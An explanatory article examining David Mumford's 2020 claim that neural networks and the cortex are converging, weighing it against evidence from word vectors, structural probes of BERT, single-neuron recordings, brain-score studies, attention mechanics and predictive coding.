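# David Mumford on the convergence of artificial neural networks and the human brain

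## Who is David Mumford, and how did he think about brains and machines before 2020?

David Mumford, born in 1937, is a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1974 for his work in algebraic geometry. In his forties, he left that field to study vision and the brain. On 1 October 2020 he published the blog post "The Astonishing Convergence of AI and the Human Brain". He argued that much of AI's very fast progress over the previous decade had come with better models of the brain, and he expected all future AI to use similar structures, possibly with some enhancements.

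He was 83 at the time and had been thinking about both brains and machines for nearly forty years. Before that he worked in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. In *David Mumford*, a review of Mumford's collected essays, Müller-Stach (2024) places him with Alexander Grothendieck among the people who shaped the modern field. He specialised in moduli spaces, which are maps on which every point stands for one object of a given kind. Barry Mazur, one of his oldest friends, gives a simple example in his review *On Numbers and the World*. Any triangle can be rescaled so that its longest side has length 1, laid with that side along a line, and flipped if necessary. The position of the third corner then fixes the triangle's shape, so the region of possible positions is a map of all triangle shapes, with the equilateral triangle at the top.

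Mumford's change of field began at a conference in Ravello, where he and the mathematician Jayant Shah talked about artificial intelligence over duty-free whiskey, as he recalls in the preface to the draft of *Numbers and the World* (2022). They taught themselves computer science and neurobiology. Mumford worked on vision for about twenty years, retired from teaching in 2007 and started his blog in 2014.

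He also took part in experiments. On his web page *Work on Biology and Psychophysics of Vision* he lists a study with the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Stephen Kosslyn on teaching pigeons the relation "inside", and a series of papers with his former student Tai Sing Lee on neural activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. He knows that researchers in other fields often distrust a "visiting mathematician" and see such visitors as "aggressive amateurs". He thinks the distrust has some validity but finds it very frustrating.

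### Neurons, networks and training

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal along a single fibre, the axon. The axon also branches, and its branches make contact with the dendrites of other neurons at points called synapses. Some synapses excite the receiving neuron and others inhibit it. The signals are electrical pulses, or spikes, that last a millisecond or two and are all alike, so a neuron's output varies only in when and how often it fires. The cortex is the six-layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Mumford takes it to be the seat of cognitive intelligence, as opposed to instinct, muscular skill and routine.

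A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, each a crude imitation of a neuron. A unit takes the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer below, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A weight corresponds to a synapse's strength, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition, and the output corresponds to the neuron's firing rate. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 1 and −0.5, and b = 0, the output is 0.5. If the second weight is −1 instead, the total is −1, so the output is 0.

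Programmers set the weights by training the network on examples. In the simplest kind of training, they know the right answer for each example and measure the network's error, for instance by adding up the squared differences between its outputs and those answers. Then every weight moves a little in whichever direction reduces the error, and the cycle repeats. Back propagation computes how each weight affects the error. It starts at the output layer and works down, reusing each layer's results in the layer beneath, which makes the calculation practical even for enormous networks. In *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning*, Mumford (2020) says that in his lectures he trains a network of 12 weights in front of the audience until it can tell points inside a circle from points outside. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 175 billion weights and learned by the same basic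 procedure.

GPT-3 is a transformer, a network design introduced in 2017 and used in today's language models. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates that vector through attention to other words.

### A shared problem, and a way to solve it

Mumford took from David Marr, the neuroscientist who wrote *Vision* (1982), the conviction that people who study brains and people who build machines share the same subject. A camera and an eye both produce an array of brightness values, which a computer or a brain must turn into a description of objects in space. Marr thought one could work out what this task requires before asking how particular hardware carries it out. Mumford paraphrases him as calling for a unified "theory of the computation" that would underlie implementations in both silicon and neural tissue. Marr also advised starting with vision because it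 is simpler than thought in general. Mumford and Shah found it encouraging that animals as different as octopuses and people had mastered vision.

Their best-known joint work, the Mumford–Shah functional, is an example of such a theory. It scores any proposed division of an image into regions. The score rises when the simplified picture differs from the original, when brightness varies within a region, and when the boundaries are long. The best division has the lowest score, regardless of whether a computer or a brain finds it.

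However, Marr's view does not by itself predict what Mumford announced in 2020. Two systems can share a theory of the computation and have no mechanism in common. For example, a pocket calculator and a child with a pencil both add, but in quite different ways. The claim that AI software has come to resemble the cortex is stronger because it is about methods as well as problems, and it needs its own evidence.

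Mumford drew the mathematics from Ulf Grenander, a statistician at Brown University who called his approach pattern theory. It assumes that any signal has hidden causes. The pixels of a photograph, for example, depend on which objects were there, where they stood and how the light fell. A pattern theorist writes down how probable each arrangement of causes is, and how probable each signal is given its causes. The result is a generative model, which can produce new examples of its data as well as label given ones. Drawing random samples from the model and checking whether they look real is a severe test. A model that produces faces with three eyes fails to capture something about faces, even if it sorts photographs well.

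Perception then means running the model backwards, from signal to cause, by Bayes's rule:

P(cause | signal) ∝ P(signal | cause) × P(cause)

Suppose you see a dark shape on a chair at dusk. Before looking, you would have put the chance of a cat at 10% and of a folded coat at 90%. A cat would produce that outline 60% of the time, and a coat only 5%. Multiplying the two numbers for each possibility gives 0.06 for the cat and 0.045 for the coat, so the cat is now the better guess, at about 57% (0.06 / 0.105). This estimate depends on both your prior expectation that cats are rarely on that chair and the outline you see.

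A whole scene has far too many possible causes to go through in this way. Analysis by synthesis searches among them by guessing a cause, generating the signal it should have produced, comparing this with the signal that arrived, and correcting the guess where the two differ. Mumford's theory of the cortex from the early 1990s grew out of this idea. In that theory, feedback pathways carry expectations drawn from memory to areas nearer the senses. His complaint in 2019 that neural networks only label things also grew out of analysis by synthesis.

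### Grammar in pictures and sandwiches

Grenander's models were graphs, with parts that bond to one another under constraints. In October 2016, in *Grammar isn't merely part of language*, Mumford (2016) applied this approach to an old dispute among linguists. Noam Chomsky holds that a mutation gave early humans a language organ with a universal grammar. Daniel Everett, who learned the language of the Pirahã people of the Amazon, found little of that grammar in it and apparently no embedded clauses. Mumford thought both men were wrong. He argued that grammar in language is a recent extension of much older grammars in the brains of all intelligent animals, which use them to interpret what they sense and organise what they do.

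He could say this because he defined grammar broadly, as anything hierarchical with interchangeable parts and constraints on how they combine. A parse tree is a diagram that shows the hierarchy in a sentence by breaking it into nested clauses, phrases, and words. A phrase like "for Margaret" is interchangeable because it can go into endless other sentences. Constraints apply when a toddler says she wants to make cookies and then has to call them "them", not "it".

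One of his pictures shows a man standing in a field with his head against the skyline. The head interrupts both the sky and the field. Mumford's tree for it looks roughly like this:

```
scene
├── man
│   ├── head
│   │   ├── patch in front of the sky
│   │   └── patch in front of the field
│   └── torso
├── sky
│   ├── visible sky
│   └── hidden sky, behind the head
└── field
    ├── visible field
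    └── hidden field, behind the head
```

The horizon divides the background of the head in two, but a viewer joins the upper and lower patches into one head, and joins the head and torso into one man. The viewer also fills in sky and field that the image doesn't show. Parts of the tree are interchangeable, so a horse can replace the man while the rest of the tree can stay the same. Parts also constrain each other, since a head has to be in the right place on a torso and a plausible size.

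Mumford even found a visual counterpart to the long-range grammatical agreement that linguists emphasize. In "Which problems did you say your professor said she thought were unsolvable?", the verb "were" must agree with "problems" across three embedded clauses. In another of his images, some trees disappear behind a man whose arm overlaps a teepee, then reappear on the other side of the teepee, and their colour must match on both sides.

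Actions break up in the same way. If a child writes down the steps for making a peanut butter sandwich, you can divide each step further. For example, "walk to the refrigerator" becomes locating it, judging the distance, stepping around obstacles and reaching for the handle. Mumford credits the idea to the linguist Philip Lieberman, who had drawn up grammars for motor activity in 1984. Actions and plans have complications that sentences and still pictures lack: one step may cause another, several people may have to act together, and a single plan can unfold in many ways. In the book version, Mumford extends the scheme to videos, social groups and categories, and adds that every such grammar should be statistical, because real constraints are seldom absolute.

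Mumford's evidence about the brain itself is strongest at the bottom of the visual tree. Statistical analysis shows that the smallest patches of natural images are overwhelmingly uniform or contain an edge, a bar or a blob, and recordings from the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, give the same list. Higher up, he relied on the gestalt psychologists, who showed how readily people group separated fragments and infer hidden ones. Their work is good evidence that people recover the structure of a scene, but it doesn't show that the cortex holds anything like a tree. Mumford ended the post by calling the question of how the brain does it one of the most fundamental in the field. By 2020 he had concluded, from work on language models, that the trees may be only implicit.

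### The essay's later life

Later in October 2020, Mumford put a revised version of the convergence post on the preprint server arXiv under the more sober title *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning*. He dropped an opening remark that, alarmingly, nobody would be able to understand the decisions of future robots, but he kept the worry in his last paragraph. He added a passage on the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's account of consciousness and a sentence calling the representation of words by vectors a "major convergence" with actual neural activity.

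The American Mathematical Society published the book in 2023, with the essay as a chapter titled "Linking deep learning and cortical functions", directly after the one on parse trees. Judging by the draft, Mumford changed little of the argument. He explained training at more length and remarked that the name "deep learning" was pure PR. In 2020 he had written that transformers had made no impressive headway in computer vision; he revised this to say they were "only beginning" to make it. He also added a paragraph looking forward, with some trepidation, to the day when someone trains a robot to see, hear and move and turns it loose in a lab to learn what motivates people and how to help them.

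The most important change is a note at the end, which he wrote after coming across Dehaene's 2023 lectures. In the 2020 text he had argued that the brain, like a neural network, spreads information over many cells, so the firing of a single cell has no simple meaning. Dehaene described neurons in the face area of the monkey brain that respond to specific qualities, such as hair length, age or the angle of view. Mumford conceded that recordings from single cells may, to some extent, reveal the content of thoughts after all. He left the original argument unchanged, although the note gives good reason to doubt it.

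He returned to the subject in a lecture in Beijing in July 2023. The lecture became the paper "Consciousness, Robots, and DNA", posted in January 2024, and he wrote another sequel in 2026.

There are few direct replies to the AI chapter. Mazur takes up its point about size. Galileo observed that nobody can enlarge a building or an animal indefinitely without changing its proportions or materials. Yet a mouse has about 13 million cortical neurons and a human about 16 billion, in much the same arrangement, and neural networks also work at very different sizes. Mazur seems to enjoy this point but does not test it. Müller-Stach writes that the chapters on parse trees and AI fascinated him more than any others, and singles out the finding that networks can learn syntax implicitly. Darren Glass's *Reviews* (2024), a notice in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, recommends the whole collection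 as clear and accessible. All three reviewers are mathematicians writing about a colleague's essays, so their approval is weak evidence about how the cortex works.

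## Where does Mumford see neural networks and the brain converging?

Mumford starts from the simple unit described earlier, which he writes for a whole layer at once:

φ(x)ᵢ = max[0, Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ]

Here Mᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. Mumford admits that this formula keeps little of the biology. It replaces a train of spikes with one number, the firing rate, and assumes that a neuron just adds up its weighted inputs. The units also sit in layers and send signals only upwards, without loops. He says that all of these simplifications are false, and adds another that neuroscientists made, that each cell stands for one particular thing.

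Biological neurons are much more complex than the units in artificial networks. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), a modern network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. Even a maggot has a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that only signals how far the body has stretched.

Neural networks and the brain can be converging even if they are still very different. To show that they are, Mumford has to show that the changes that improved neural networks also made them more like the cortex.

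### Small changes to the plain design

Skip connections let a layer receive input from layers further down as well as from the one directly beneath it. A residual network adds the activity of layer n − 2 to that of layer n, so the layers in between only have to learn a correction. Mumford points out that the cortex doesn't process signals in a rigid sequence of stages either. This is the best of his minor comparisons, because some pathways in the visual cortex do bypass intermediate areas. The blog post *Serendipitous connections* interprets the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas that identifies objects, as a residual network. However, a bypass doesn't show that the cortex adds signals together and learns corrections.

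Dropout sets a random share of the units to zero during training, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Mumford compares this to the way we can still think when some neurons malfunction. The results are similar in that both systems keep working when some parts fail, but the similarity is loose, since the same is true of an aeroplane with a spare engine.

Normalisation adjusts each unit so that its responses to a random batch of examples have a steady average and spread. Mumford thinks this is something like "regulating chemicals in the neuron". He doesn't name a chemical, and a brain never receives a batch of unrelated examples at once, so the comparison is little more than a metaphor.

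He has also chosen the examples that suit him. Back propagation matters more than any of these changes, and Quanta Magazine notes that it didn't come directly from neuroscience. Networks also lack some things that brains depend on, such as neuromodulators, which are chemicals that spread through brain regions and change how cells behave for seconds or minutes. "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network," the neurobiologist Mac Shine told the magazine. The magazine also reports preliminary work that favours Mumford, in which Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University found that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates.

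### Meaning spread over many cells

Mumford's case depends much more on how brains and networks represent information. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the primary visual cortex of cats. Each cell seemed to have a preferred stimulus, such as a bar or a blob at one place on the retina. Perhaps cells higher up responded to more elaborate stimuli, up to a cell that fires if and only if you are looking at your grandmother. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces the name "grandmother cell" to the neuroscientist Lettvin, and a similar idea to his contemporary Konorski. If this idea were right, anyone with enough electrodes and a list of each cell's preferred stimulus could read an animal's thoughts.

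According to Mumford, this idea "hit a brick wall" when researchers recorded from higher visual areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. Cells there responded to shapes, textures and perhaps the identity of objects, but each cell responded in varying degrees to a huge number of combinations. He concluded that the brain uses a distributed representation, in which the joint firing of a large population of cells carries the information.

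If two cells fire at rates 9 and 2 for a cat, 8 and 3 for a dog, and 1 and 9 for a car, the pair of rates distinguishes the three and places the cat near the dog, even though neither cell alone represents "cat". Mumford thinks the cortex represents things this way, but with a thousand dimensions or more.

Language software came to use the same kind of code for practical reasons. A photograph is already an array of numbers, whereas words are just a list in a dictionary. In 2013 a team at Google published word2vec, an algorithm that gives each word a vector and places words that often occur near each other close together, so "rain" is nearer to "clouds" than to "dad". Hundreds of dimensions leave room for a word's grammatical role, its meaning and its other associations.

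This convergence is more impressive than a copied feature would be, because the Google team had no need to imitate the visual cortex. But it may be less specific than Mumford thinks, since any system that has to represent thousands of items and their similarities benefits from spreading them over many numbers.

### Are there cells for single words?

Mumford added that, "needless to say", nobody had found a neuron in the human brain that responds to only one word. He had in mind recordings from awake patients during epilepsy surgery.

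Recordings from epilepsy patients had already produced evidence that was awkward for Mumford. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes how the neuroscientist Quian Quiroga and colleagues found a neuron in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, that fired in response to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. Neuroscientists call such neurons concept cells. They don't always respond to only one person. The Winfrey cell also fired weakly to Whoopi Goldberg, and a famous "Jennifer Aniston" cell responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow.

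The newest count comes from Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. They recorded 1,415 units, meaning single neurons or small clusters whose signals an electrode can't separate, in 17 patients. Of these, 314 responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, and 86 of the 314 also responded to the written name of its subject.

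Two things limit what this shows. The patients saw a very small sample of the things they knew, so a cell that responds to only one picture in a hundred could respond to about a hundred of the ten thousand people and objects someone might recognise. Also, 71 of the 86 concept cells were in the hippocampus and the amygdala, which lie outside the six-layered cortex Mumford is writing about.

*Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing his claim, because the study used words and recorded from the cortex. Thirteen patients listened to sentences while the researchers recorded 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex. The researchers used word vectors to sort the words into nine groups, such as food, animals and actions. Forty-eight neurons, or one in six, responded selectively to particular groups,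 and most of these responded to just one. From the combined activity of those 48 neurons, a computer could identify the group of a new word 36% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

The neurons' responses also depended on context. When patients heard the same words in random order, average selectivity fell from 0.34 to 0.19, on a scale where 1 means that a cell responds to only one group. In this respect, the neurons are closer to a transformer, which revises a word's vector according to the rest of the sentence, than to word2vec, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

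Other recordings give mixed evidence. Yan and Hayden (2026) report that hippocampal neurons respond to many unrelated words rather than matching words one-to-one. But in *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations*, hippocampal cells selective for a particular noun became active again when a pronoun referred to it.

So Mumford's sentence about words holds if taken literally, because a cell that responds to a person's face, her name and the word "she" is not a cell for one word. But his broader claim, that the firing of single cells has no simple meaning, is too strong. Some cells have a preference that can be described in a few words, though researchers still get better results by reading many cells together.

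### The tree inside BERT

Distributed representations raised a problem for Mumford's own theory of grammar, which was where a network made of vectors would store parse trees if thinking depends on them.

BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, produces a vector for each word in a sentence. It learned by predicting removed words and whether one sentence followed another, without being given parse trees. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether BERT's vectors contained these trees.

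Their trees link words directly to one another. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the word "was" is one link away from "chef" and four links away from "store", even though "store" stands right next to it. Hewitt and Manning looked for a single matrix B that would make this true for every pair of words in every sentence:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between word i and word j

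Here hᵢ and hⱼ are BERT's vectors for the two words. They left BERT alone and trained only B, using sentences that came with known parse trees. For new sentences, they then computed the distances, joined the words into the tree with the smallest total distance, and counted how many of its links were correct. They did the same for several comparisons:

| What supplied the tree | Links correct |
|---|---|
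| Word vectors with no context | 26.8% |
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% |
| The same word vectors passed through a network with random weights | 59.8% |
| ELMo, an earlier language model | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

A network that has learned nothing gets almost 60%, so the fairest measure of what training added is the gain of about 23 points.

Mumford's summary is roughly right but wrong in some details. He says projections to "say 20 dimensions" predicted the true parse tree with 80% accuracy. For the 82.5% result, B could use all 1,024 dimensions, and accuracy kept improving up to about 64 or 128. The percentage also measures correct links, not whole trees. At this rate, about three of the 19 links in a 20-word sentence would be wrong. The preprint number in his footnote can't be right either, since it dates from March 2018, months before BERT came out.

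These caveats don't undermine the main result, which changed Mumford's mind. He and his colleague Song-Chun Zhu had argued that any account of thinking needs an explicit graph of parts and wholes. BERT handled language well without one, yet the geometry of its vectors contained something close to the tree. Mumford had found grammar even outside language, in peanut butter sandwiches, so it was a considerable concession when he concluded that the graphs "may merely be implicit".

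Mumford then went further than the experiment supports, writing that transformers find the syntax of a sentence and use it to fill in the missing word. Hewitt cautions in his own explanation of the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, that a probe shows only whether a model encodes something in a form the probe can extract. The information could sit in the vectors without affecting the model's predictions. To show that BERT uses the tree information, someone would have to alter or erase it inside the model and check whether the predictions change accordingly. Even if BERT does use implicit trees, that shows only that implicit trees in the cortex are possible, not that they are likely.

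### Mice, people and GPT-3

Mumford also makes a simpler argument from scale. The human cortex has roughly 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. Most large organisations need radical changes to grow that much, but the mammalian cortex has kept the same six layers, the same kinds of cell and the same basic areas. He mentions exceptions, such as the simplified layers in whales and the unusually large human prefrontal lobe, but doesn't think they matter much.

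Mumford says neural networks have "the same remarkable resilience to scaling", since one training method works for both his 12-weight lecture demonstration and GPT-3.

The comparison between those two networks is too favorable, because the lecture network has a different design and a trivial task. It shows only that the training method scales. Pythia, a family of language models that share their training data, is a better example. Eight of them range from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, a nearly 500-fold difference. All eight learn, and the larger ones can do things that the smallest can't.

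Still, the ability of both the cortex and a transformer to grow is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. Both repeat a standard component many times, and such designs tend to scale well whatever the component does. The argument does support the narrower conclusion that neither system needed a new principle at each size.

### Can anyone read a distributed code?

Mumford inferred that if machines spread their information over huge numbers of units, as he thinks brains do, it will be "hard to impossible" to know why a machine has concluded something. He expected this to be true of all future AI.

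A distributed code can still be readable. Hewitt and Manning recovered most of a parse tree with a single matrix, and Jamali and colleagues recovered some information about a word's meaning from a few dozen neurons.

Researchers have since begun switching off parts of language models as well as observing them. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) identified "language units" inside models with a test that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in people, which compares responses to sentences with responses to material such as lists of non-words. Switching these units off made the models much worse at language, while switching off random units did far less damage. According to EPFL's *New preprint* (2025), the team examined 18 models and also found units that mirror the brain networks for understanding other minds and for demanding tasks in general.

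*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes a model trained so that its internal activity no longer predicted recordings from human brains very well, while trying to preserve its ability to model text. It did worse on linguistic tasks than a control model that had kept its likeness to the brain. This shows that the information the two systems share matters for the model's performance, but not that being brain-like is itself what helps, because removing information about grammar would harm any system that works with language.

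Results like these are evidence against "impossible", because researchers can find out where a model keeps certain abilities and what happens without them. But "hard" still applies, because these results are a long way from explaining why a model gave one particular answer, which is what worried Mumford.

### Measuring the likeness

Brain recordings also allow a more direct test of convergence, at least for language. The human language network is a set of regions, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond strongly to sentences and very little to music or arithmetic. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, compared this network with those eight Pythia models at 34 points during their training.

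They gave the models the same text that people had read or heard during brain recordings. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts brain activity from the activity of selected units in the model, and tested it on stories or topics left out of the fitting. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, adjusted for how well other people's brains predict the same person's responses. Keeping whole topics out of the fitting halved the raw scores, so studies that use sentences from one topic in both the fitting and the test make models look more brain-like than they are.

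The models' likeness to the brain hardly changed over about the first 128 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. It then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and stayed level until training ended at 300 billion. It followed the models' grammatical ability much more closely than their reasoning or knowledge of the world, which kept improving after the likeness levelled off. Larger models weren't reliably more brain-like when the researchers compared equal numbers of units. As models became better than people at predicting the next word, their difficulty in predicting words matched human reading times less well.

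*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that after about 10 billion tokens of training, just when models master grammar, they suddenly become better at predicting activity in the left hemisphere than in the right. General improvement in the models wouldn't obviously favour one side of the brain, so their likeness to the brain seems to have something to do with language in particular.

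This result partly supports Mumford's view. Language models and the brain's language network do share information about sentences, though nobody designed the models to do so. But he linked AI's progress to its growing resemblance to the brain, and these models kept improving after the resemblance stopped growing. Their later abilities may resemble the workings of other parts of the brain, but this study didn't set out to test that.

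Some neuroscientists and historians think comparing neural networks to the brain is misguided. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as simple logic devices, the ancestors of today's artificial neurons. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that their framework is "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems work. Tomaso Poggio, a founder of computational neuroscience, called artificial neurons "caricatures", a word Mumford also uses. Yet in the same article Jenelle Feather, who studies such models, says that today's algorithms are significantly more like parts of a real brain than any earlier ones. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) takes a similar view but denies a one-to-one correspondence. Language models, for instance, learn to predict where a line of text will break.

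Cobb and Poggio disagree with Feather less than it seems, because they are talking about cells and wiring, while Feather is talking about how well models account for the brain's activity. Mumford needs both kinds of likeness, and brain scores can't show that the cells and wiring are alike. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that untrained models, whose weights are random, still reach about half the score of trained ones. An untrained model's score depends most on whether it combines information from several words. Attention does this, but so do older designs that read one word at a time, and even an average of the word vectors scores better than a network that sees only the last word.

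## Could the cortex do what a transformer does?

Mumford concluded from the success of transformers that a network needs more than weighted sums to take account of context. He had already described the difficulty in *Issues in the Mathematical Modeling of Cortical Functioning and Thought* (Mumford, 1997). If single units stand for red, green, square and triangle, a scene with a red square and a green triangle switches on the same four units as a scene with a green square and a red triangle. Something has to link each colour to its shape, and the link has to be temporary, because the next scene may pair them differently.

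### Attention, step by step

Attention makes temporary links between words. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built a transformer for translation. Its encoder, the half that reads the input sentence, has six layers and gives each word a vector of 512 numbers. Mumford writes the attention step for one word as:

Catₕ Σ_α softmax_α [ C · (X Wₕ^Q) · (Y_α Wₕ^K)ᵗ ] Y_α Wₕ^V

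X is the vector of the word to be updated, and the Y_α are the vectors of the words in its context. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Multiply X by the matrix W^Q to get a query of 64 numbers. Multiply each Y by W^K to get a key and by W^V to get a value, also 64 numbers each.
2. Take the dot product of the query with each key, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Multiply by the constant C. This gives each context word a score.
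3. Apply softmax: raise e to the power of each score and divide by the sum, so the scores become positive weights that add up to 1.
4. Multiply each value by its weight and add them up.
5. Do all this in eight "heads" at once, each with its own matrices (h is the head's number). "Cat" joins the eight results into 512 numbers. A final matrix mixes them, and the transformer adds the outcome to X.

Suppose the word "it" has the query (1, 0), "cat" has the key (2, 0), and "mat" has the key (0, 2). With C = 1, the scores are 2 for "cat" and 0 for "mat". Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 1/8.39 = 0.12. If the values are (5, 1) for "cat" and (1, 5) for "mat", the result is about (4.5, 1.5), so "it" gets most of its information from "cat".

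Mumford's formula is correct, but his explanation in words is misleading. He writes that each head finds the key closest to the query, using a measure of the distance between them. The head actually compares the query with every key, including the word's own, and they all contribute. It compares them with a dot product, which isn't a distance. If the key for "cat" were (4, 0), it would be farther from the query, yet its score would double. He also says the sentence comes in one word at a time, but the encoder takes in all the words together and needs an extra signal for their order.

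Mumford counts 6 × 8 × 3 × 64 × 512 weights for the queries, keys and values, or "roughly 5 million". The exact figure is 4,718,592, but it covers only part of the model. With its final mixing matrix, each attention step has 1,048,576 weights. The encoder has six attention steps, one per layer. The decoder, which writes the translation, has two in each of its six layers, one for the words already written and one for the encoder's output. The model's 18 attention steps therefore have about 18.9 million weights in total.

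For the comparison with the brain, the score matters most. Apart from the constant, it has the form

x · M · y, where M = W^Q (W^K)ᵗ

M is a 512 × 512 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because each word is reduced to 64 numbers before the two are compared. A head can therefore compare words on at most 64 features. In a product of x and y, y determines how much x counts, whereas in a weighted sum x contributes the same amount whatever y is. A large network of simple units can approximate a product, but attention computes it directly. Mumford looks for this operation in neurons.

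In his 1997 paper, Mumford considered probability models with "address variables", a forerunner of attention. The value of an address variable is the name of another variable, which creates a temporary link between the two. An address variable points to a single item, while attention spreads its link over all the items.

### Multiplication in a dendrite

Mumford's first candidate is the pyramidal cell, the main excitatory neuron of the cortex. About two thirds of cortical neurons are pyramidal cells, and in humans each can have up to 30,000 synapses. Their dendrites contain voltage-sensitive channels and can produce their own spikes, which may travel towards the cell body or away from it.

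The basal dendrites, which branch near the bottom of the cell body, also have NMDA receptors. These respond strongly to new excitation only if earlier input has already raised the voltage in that part of the dendrite. They can keep the voltage up for 100 milliseconds or more, a state neuroscientists call an NMDA plateau.

Detecting a coincidence is the simplest kind of multiplication. If 1 means a signal is present and 0 means it is absent, the product of two signals is 1 only when both are present. Mumford suggests that synapses for x and synapses for y alternate along the same dendrite. Together, NMDA receptors and the more conventional AMPA receptors might then compute a nonlinear version of x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + ….

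Researchers have measured the dendritic spikes, the plateaus and the receptors' sensitivity to coincidence, but they can only conjecture what a whole cell computes with them. In Bartlett Mel's two-layer model, each branch does a first stage of the computation and the cell combines the results, which would make one neuron a small network. Another hypothesis is that some branches are active while others are silent, so the same cell can compute different things at different times. Mumford says there is no consensus, and he offers no recording of x and y synapses paired as his sum requires.

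Even a perfect multiplier would provide only the score. Attention also requires the context items to compete for weight and their values to be delivered. Timing is also a problem, because Mumford wants the mechanism to link two words in a sentence. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2025) notes in *Thinking about thinking* that a reader's eyes jump about three times per second and take in a small group of words each time. A 100-millisecond plateau would end before the next group arrived.

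### Expectations sent down

The second candidate is feedback between cortical areas. In 1997 Mumford pointed out that whenever one area sends axons to another, the other sends axons back, so "every message seems to generate a reply".

Most neurophysiologists thought that feedback in sensory areas only focused attention, in the everyday sense, on parts of the incoming signal. Mumford thought it carried detailed expectations built from memory. In *On the computational architecture of the neocortex I* (1991), he proposed that each cortical area works with its own part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays most sensory signals to the cortex. In *On the Computational Architecture of the Neocortex II* (1992), he turned to the loops between cortical areas. In that theory, the deep pyramidal cells of a higher area send down a template, its best reconstruction of the lower area's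 data. The superficial pyramidal cells of the lower area send back only the features that the template failed to predict. All the areas work at the same time, and synchronous activity keeps the exchange in order.

Suppose you hear a muffled word in a kitchen. A higher area sends down how likely each word is there, and a lower area works out how likely each word is to produce that sound:

| Word | Expectation | Chance of this sound | Product | Share of total |
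|---|---|---|---|---|
| pear | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 75% |
| bear | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 21% |
| chair | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4% |

The sound alone favours "bear" over "pear" by two to one, but the expectation makes "pear" the better guess. The higher area then sends down a template for "pear", and the lower area sends back the mismatch, a first consonant that sounded more like a "b".

In 2020 Mumford wrote that a simple version of Bayes's rule could combine the two lists by a dot product. Here the dot product is 0.28, the overall probability of the sound. To choose a word, the cortex also has to keep the three products separate and divide each by that total. Softmax also ends by dividing each term by the total, and if its scores were the logarithms of the three products, it would give the same results. However, a transformer learns whatever scores help it predict words, and these needn't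 be the logarithms of such probabilities.

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard turned similar ideas into a working model in 1999, which became the best-known version of predictive coding. In their model, feedback carries predictions and the signals going up carry errors. After training on natural images, some of the model's units responded much less to a long bar than to a short one, as some cells in the visual cortex do, because the higher level had learned to predict long bars.

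In 2003 Mumford and Tai Sing Lee recast the 1992 theory as Bayesian inference across many levels. They drew on recordings from awake monkeys, whose early visual neurons show complex responses well after a stimulus appears, as if higher areas were influencing them. They suggested that the cortex might use something like particle filtering, an algorithm that keeps many weighted guesses at once, rather than sending down a single best template as in the 1992 theory.

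The evidence for predictive coding is mixed. *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex* describes a generative model that learns without labels and predicts many experimental results from the first two visual areas. This supports the idea that feedback carries expectations, but not the narrower claim that only prediction errors travel up to higher areas. A common laboratory test repeats one stimulus and then breaks the pattern. Neurons often respond more to the unexpected stimulus, as the theory predicts, but this could happen without any prediction, because neurons also respond less to anything repeated.

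Some pyramidal cells in layer 5 appear to fire more when feedback agrees with sensory input, whereas a cell that reports errors should fire less. *The neuroscience of transformers* (König and Negrello, 2026) reviews experiments on the apical dendrites of these cells, which extend up to layer 1 and receive much of the feedback. Weak input to these dendrites hardly affects the cell's firing on its own, but if it coincides with a spike from the cell body, it sets off a long calcium plateau and a rapid burst of spikes.

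This suggests that feedback does more than cancel what the brain already expects, though it doesn't refute the 1992 theory, in which superficial cells carry the error signal. By 1997 Mumford himself was describing messages between areas as strengthening whatever was compatible with them.

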